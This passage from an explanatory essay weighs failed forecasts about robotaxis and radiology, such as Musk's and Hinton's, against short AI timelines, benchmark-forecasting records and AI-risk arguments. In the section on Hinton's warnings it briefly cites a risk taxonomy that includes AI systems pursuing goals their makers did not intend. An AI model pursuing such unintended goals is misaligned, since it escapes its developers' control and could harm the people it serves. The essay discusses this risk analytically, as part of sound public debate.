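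Waymo also has the better-documented safety record. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82% fewer causing any injury. Its researchers adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for unreported injury crashes.

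A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile across four cities. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's study partly because the institute counted every crash that a person would normally report to the police, including many that hurt nobody. In Austin, it found that Waymo crashed about as often as people, whereas Waymo's data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The Austin sample was small, as Auto Service World notes, and the whole study covered only about 50 million of Waymo's miles.

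Waymo's figures also have limits. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Deaths are also too rare to compare precisely. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the total distance Waymo has covered. Still, the two studies together make it hard to conclude that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

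### Why the dates slipped

Musk described the main difficulty himself in 2017. He said it wasn't enough for a car to work 99.9% of the time, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would seem nearly perfect to a typical American owner, who would have to take over about once a year. With no one to take over, the same car would cause an injury every 100,000 miles if only one in ten of those mistakes hurt somebody. That is more than twice the rate for human drivers, who injure somebody about once in every 265,000 miles of city driving.

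A self-driving car can seem nearly finished when most of the work remains, and test drives can't reveal the difference. The remaining mistakes come from situations that are individually rare but too varied to list. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

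Tesla also set itself a harder problem than Waymo. Waymo maps each city first and fits its cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla uses eight cameras and aims for software that can drive anywhere. The unsupervised rides in Texas and Florida are good evidence that cameras can be enough on chosen routes. Waymo offered driverless rides first, but Tesla's approach may yet spread faster once it works, because ordinary Teslas already have the cameras.

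Musk often adds that a date depends on regulators, but regulation explains little of the delay in the United States. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Tesla first carried passengers there without an employee on board in 2026. Lambert writes that Tesla needs safety drivers in California because it doesn't want to give the state the data that a driverless permit requires. Waymo has the permits and gives most of its rides there. Regulators matter more abroad. Ehsan notes that nine EU countries have approved FSD, but only with a supervising driver.

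Musk also has a strong commercial interest in optimism. Tesla has sold FSD to owners for years by promising what it would later do, and Ehsan argues that much of the company's $1.68 trillion market value depends on autonomy. At the December meeting, minutes after the 99% forecast, Musk was more careful when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab. He said "the taxi life is a hard life" and that he expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs.

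Musk has faced few legal consequences for his overoptimism. Investors sued in 2023, alleging that his statements about self-driving amounted to securities fraud. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024 but left the investors free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The ruling was about securities law, and Musk may well have believed what he said, but Tesla's defense is a reason to give his dates little weight as forecasts.

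On a call with investors in July 2023, Musk called himself "the boy who cried FSD", referring to his past predictions about Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In the same answer, he predicted that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of that year. He added that he might be wrong again, and the software did not reach that level by the deadline.

Technical difficulty probably explains why Musk's first forecasts failed, since Urmson and GM made the same mistake at about the same time. It doesn't explain why, in 2025 and 2026, he was still predicting success within about a year, after a decade of evidence that a year was too short. Commercial interest seems the most likely reason, perhaps along with a temperament that also helped him build Tesla.

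### Do cars with remote helpers drive themselves?

Some sceptics deny that even Waymo has achieved self-driving. They argue that the public understood the promise as a car that goes anywhere without help, whereas robotaxis stay inside mapped zones and need help from remote staff in situations the software can't handle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who publishes a yearly scorecard of his own technology forecasts, has made this objection for years. The help can be frequent; Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time. Companies also save less by removing the driver if they have to pay a helper for every few cars.

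Defenders reply that a geofence is part of the definition of Level 4, and that advising a car is different from driving it. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the software stays in control. A person in an office also couldn't react fast enough to prevent most crashes, so the safety record is mainly due to the software.

If a car can still bring itself to a safe stop when its connection to a remote helper fails, as the SAE standard requires at Level 4, the helper is not its driver. But anyone steering the car from a distance is driving it while doing so. Tesla does some of this. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Musk told shareholders that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do the same isn't finished.

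The defenders have the stronger case on the word "self-driving". In April 2025 Musk said the "acid test" was whether you can go to sleep in your car and wake up at your destination. A Waymo passenger can do that today, though only within Waymo's service area and in a car the passenger doesn't own. The sceptics are right that this is much less than Level 5, which Musk was predicting in 2020 and which "everywhere on Earth" implies now. They are also right to ask how much human labour remains, and neither Waymo nor Tesla seems to publish regular figures on how often its cars need human help.

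## Do these failures undermine short AI timelines and warnings of AI risk?

People who bring up Hinton's prediction about radiologists or Musk's about robotaxis often want to cast doubt on short AI timelines, which are estimates that AI will reach human level within a few years, or on warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The failed predictions justify some doubt, but less than sceptics tend to claim. Forecasters have also often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

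### Does a bad record discredit new forecasts?

In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus uses Hinton's advice about radiologists as his main example and also includes Musk's million robotaxis. Among newer forecasts, he cites Amodei's statement in October 2024 that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could come as early as 2026. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, gave late 2026 or early 2027, and the physicist Max Tegmark endorsed the idea. Marcus calls the idea "absurd beyond words". Other sceptics also cite Amodei's coding forecast and the carmakers' missed dates, and conclude that AGI within a few years is very unlikely.

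This is a good reason not to trust the next date Musk gives. His predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier as well as later. In 2022 he said 2029, and in 2024 he said 2025 or 2026.

These failures are a much weaker argument against other forecasters than against Hinton and Musk. Marcus chose those two because they were wrong, so his list can't show how often bold forecasts fail. For that he would need all the forecasts that prominent people made at the time, including the ones that came true and the ones that turned out too cautious. And many people with short timelines never predicted anything about radiologists or robotaxis.

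Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a fairer test. It compares 421 people's predictions about AI at the end of 2025 with what happened. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This half scored slightly worse than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. That suggests people with short timelines are not unusually bad at judging AI progress. It doesn't show that their timelines are right, because predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive.

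Sceptics can also ask a confident forecaster to bet. Marcus did so in 2022, after Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, explain the terms. AI would have to do at least three of these five things:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
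- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

Marcus offered $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when they published. The terms were better than arguing about whether AI is "smarter" than people, because both sides would know in advance what counted.

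### Radiology as a canary

Gans makes a more careful argument, about jobs. Miners used to take a canary underground because gas would kill it first. Although a dead canary might have died of something else, a live one meant the air was safe. Gans thinks radiology works the same way, because it seemed more exposed to AI than almost any other job. Much of the work looked like the kind of prediction that deep learning does well. If radiologists are thriving, people in other jobs should worry less. He calls the case very informative, though not a perfect signal.

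His explanation is that AI makes predictions, but a job consists of many decisions, and prediction is only one part of each. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans and his co-authors wrote after Hinton's talk, listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. Marcus makes a similar point about engineering with what he calls the 80:20 rule, that a demonstration that handles 80% of a problem is easy to build, but the last 20% is often very hard.

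Radiologists' continued employment is reassuring only for workers in similar conditions, and radiologists had unusual protection. Payment rules and malpractice policies kept a doctor on each scan, and most of the software was narrow. Programmers have far less protection, because nobody needs a licence to merge code and a team can usually test it before release. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic within two years, much faster than it spread through radiology.

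Radiology is good evidence about how slowly AI spreads through a regulated profession, but it is little evidence about when AI will reach a given level of ability. A system could match people at nearly everything while hospitals still required a doctor's signature. Dans (2026) takes a similar view in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, arguing that Hinton was right about the technology but misunderstood the job.

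Gans's own forecast of what AI could do has not held up well. He wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for, but Alibaba's model now does roughly that for images of the abdomen.

His explanation of why jobs survive has held up better, even in software, where Amodei says Anthropic's engineers have moved on to the other parts of the work. It is uncertain how long that will last, since AI companies are trying to automate those parts too.

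### Hinton's warnings of catastrophe

Hinton now warns that AI could threaten humanity. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that he calls the systems companies are building "alien beings". Some sceptics see his mistake about radiologists as a reason to discount such warnings.

In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative news site Townhall, Bolt (2026) argues that Hinton's being so wrong about a field next to his own is a reason to distrust politicians and activists who know less and want sweeping bans. He concludes that it is unwise to legislate, or even debate, from such ignorance.

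The argument for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on a date, though. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, sort the risks by cause: people misusing AI, AI systems pursuing goals that their makers didn't intend, and harm that emerges as society comes to depend on AI. For example, if a model gives a novice the help needed to make a biological weapon, more people can make one, whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2040. A critic could dispute that models will give such help, or that the help would be enough, but Hinton's date for radiologists has no bearing on either point.

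Hinton was too early about the software, but he was much further off about how hospitals work. Overestimating how quickly hospitals will adopt a tool is different from overestimating the harm it can do. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to wait for a regulator to clear it or an insurer to cover it, so most of what protected radiologists' jobs would not protect against misuse.

Bolt's point about ignorance also counts against his own view, because if even experts can't predict what AI will do, nobody can be confident that it will be safe. Grey and Segerie list unpredictability as one factor that makes every risk worse, because new abilities often appear sooner than experts expect. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did.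 Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are.

Bolt's argument is stronger on jobs. Grey and Segerie include mass unemployment among their risks, and the radiology case is direct evidence that AI can get good at a task without putting people out of work. Missed dates also matter when a warning depends on timing. A government deciding whether to take costly emergency measures this year needs to know whether the danger is two years away or thirty.

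Even if all these objections hold, the failed forecasts show that confidence and authority are weak evidence by themselves. Hinton had better credentials than almost anyone, and he was still wrong about radiologists. Anyone who believes his warnings about catastrophe only because of his reputation is making the same mistake as the students who gave up radiology in 2016.

### Do AI forecasts err in one direction?

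Sceptics often assume that people who forecast AI progress are nearly always too optimistic. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the standard study of AGI forecasts, collected 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The study found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

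Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, but that finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently mistaken a column about how each prediction was made for one about who was an expert. Several people, including I. J. Good, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers'. The tendency to predict dates in that range is real, but it is strongest among people who work on AGI.

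Until AGI arrives, every predicted AGI date that has passed was too early. Dates that will turn out to be too late are still in the future, so a study of passed dates can't find them and doesn't prove that forecasters are over-optimistic.

If researchers always said "twenty years from now", their predicted date would get a year later every year. Lately it has been getting earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date in the largest survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. The new dates may still be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues stress that few forecasts have come due that could be used to check them.

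Short-range forecasts are more useful here because they can turn out too slow as well as too fast. In August 2021, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a contest with cash prizes for predicting AI scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best model scored 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score by then was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that struck Steinhardt as fast. When his group first released MATH, someone told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

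Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. The contest website limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain part of the miss. But he had also paid a respected forecasting team, which had no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026, higher than the team thought likely.

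The table puts the contest next to Epoch AI's survey.

| Measure | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
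| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but by much less in 2025 than in 2022. Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in the contest's second year, and both results fell near the middle of his range (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, 2023). Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark.

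Forecasts about things other than test scores have a different record. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they may be a poor guide to the years since. The revenue figure for 2025 is a big exception to the idea that AI impresses people faster than it becomes useful.

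Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were also too optimistic about one benchmark, which measured whether a model still recognises an image that someone has altered to fool it. This benchmark tests robustness, and a lack of robustness held back both radiology software and self-driving cars. Hinton and Musk seem to have gone wrong in the same area where forecasters in general expected too much.

### A sceptic's scorecard

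Brooks is one of the few sceptics with a long public record of dated forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that he has been "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and they were at about 10% in late 2025. He also lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as met.

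Many of his own forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Strictly, such a forecast can fail only if the event happens before that year, so anyone who picks distant enough years will look accurate for a long time.

Brooks's most disputed score concerns robotaxis. He predicted that no service would carry passengers between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032. He admits that Waymo now has something that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread started by calvinfo on the forum Hacker News, one commenter accused him of "rules lawyering" and said he had also excluded small four-legged robots from a prediction about robots moving around a home by adding conditions that weren't in the original. Others defended him, saying that such robots barge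 through clutter without understanding it and that Waymo keeps secret how often its cars get remote help.

The complaint about Waymo is mostly right. A car that receives remote advice can still be driving itself, and the prediction allowed for a restricted area. Brooks has a point about "arbitrary" destinations, since Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door, but a neutral judge would probably still mark the prediction as too pessimistic.

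Some of his newer judgements soon looked wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real robotaxi service and was years away from realistically deploying a car without a steering wheel. By December, Tesla was giving unsupervised rides in Texas and Florida and had begun registering cars without steering wheels in large numbers.

### Cautious forecasts that are still open

Most experts are also more cautious in their forecasts than the leaders of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of its panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. But the experts disagreed widely with one another and were unsure of their own answers, so the panel's median does not reflect a strong consensus.

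Marcus's own forecast is not due yet either. He doubted that AI would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work alone within the next few years, and noted that people were still choosing the research goals. He also argued that AI had no firm grasp of sound logic. That claim looks weaker in mathematics, where the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. However, FrontierMath problems have known answers, so solving them is not the same as doing original research.

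The 2022 bet runs until 2029. The cooking task looks furthest off. Brooks wrote in January that nobody had shown a home robot that could cross a cluttered house with even one step. But Musk would need only three of the five tasks to win, and the other four don't require a robot.

### Saying "next year" for ten years

Suppose an enthusiast predicts every January that a technology will arrive next year, and she is wrong ten times and right the eleventh. How seriously should a listener have taken her predictions?

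Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that it will arrive in any given year. That gives a 5% chance that it will arrive in the first year. The enthusiast would say "next year" whether or not the technology was about to arrive, so her prediction should not change the listener's estimate.

Ten years then pass without the technology arriving. If it is possible, the chance of ten such years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%. The listener should therefore lower the probability that it is possible from 50% to about 26%, and the probability that it arrives next year to 2.6%. The long wait is evidence against the technology, but the enthusiast's ten mistakes add nothing to that evidence, because the listener would have noticed the wait without her. A sceptic who said "not next year" every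 time would have been just as uninformative, despite being right ten times out of eleven.

The sum assumes that the listener learns nothing else in those ten years. There is usually other evidence, such as rising test scores or cars covering more miles without a driver, and it can easily outweigh the evidence from the wait. Musk's record is close to the enthusiast's. His dates were little help in predicting when cars would drive themselves, but someone who decided in 2019 that his failures meant driverless taxis weren't coming would have been wrong by the end of 2020, when Waymo was running them.
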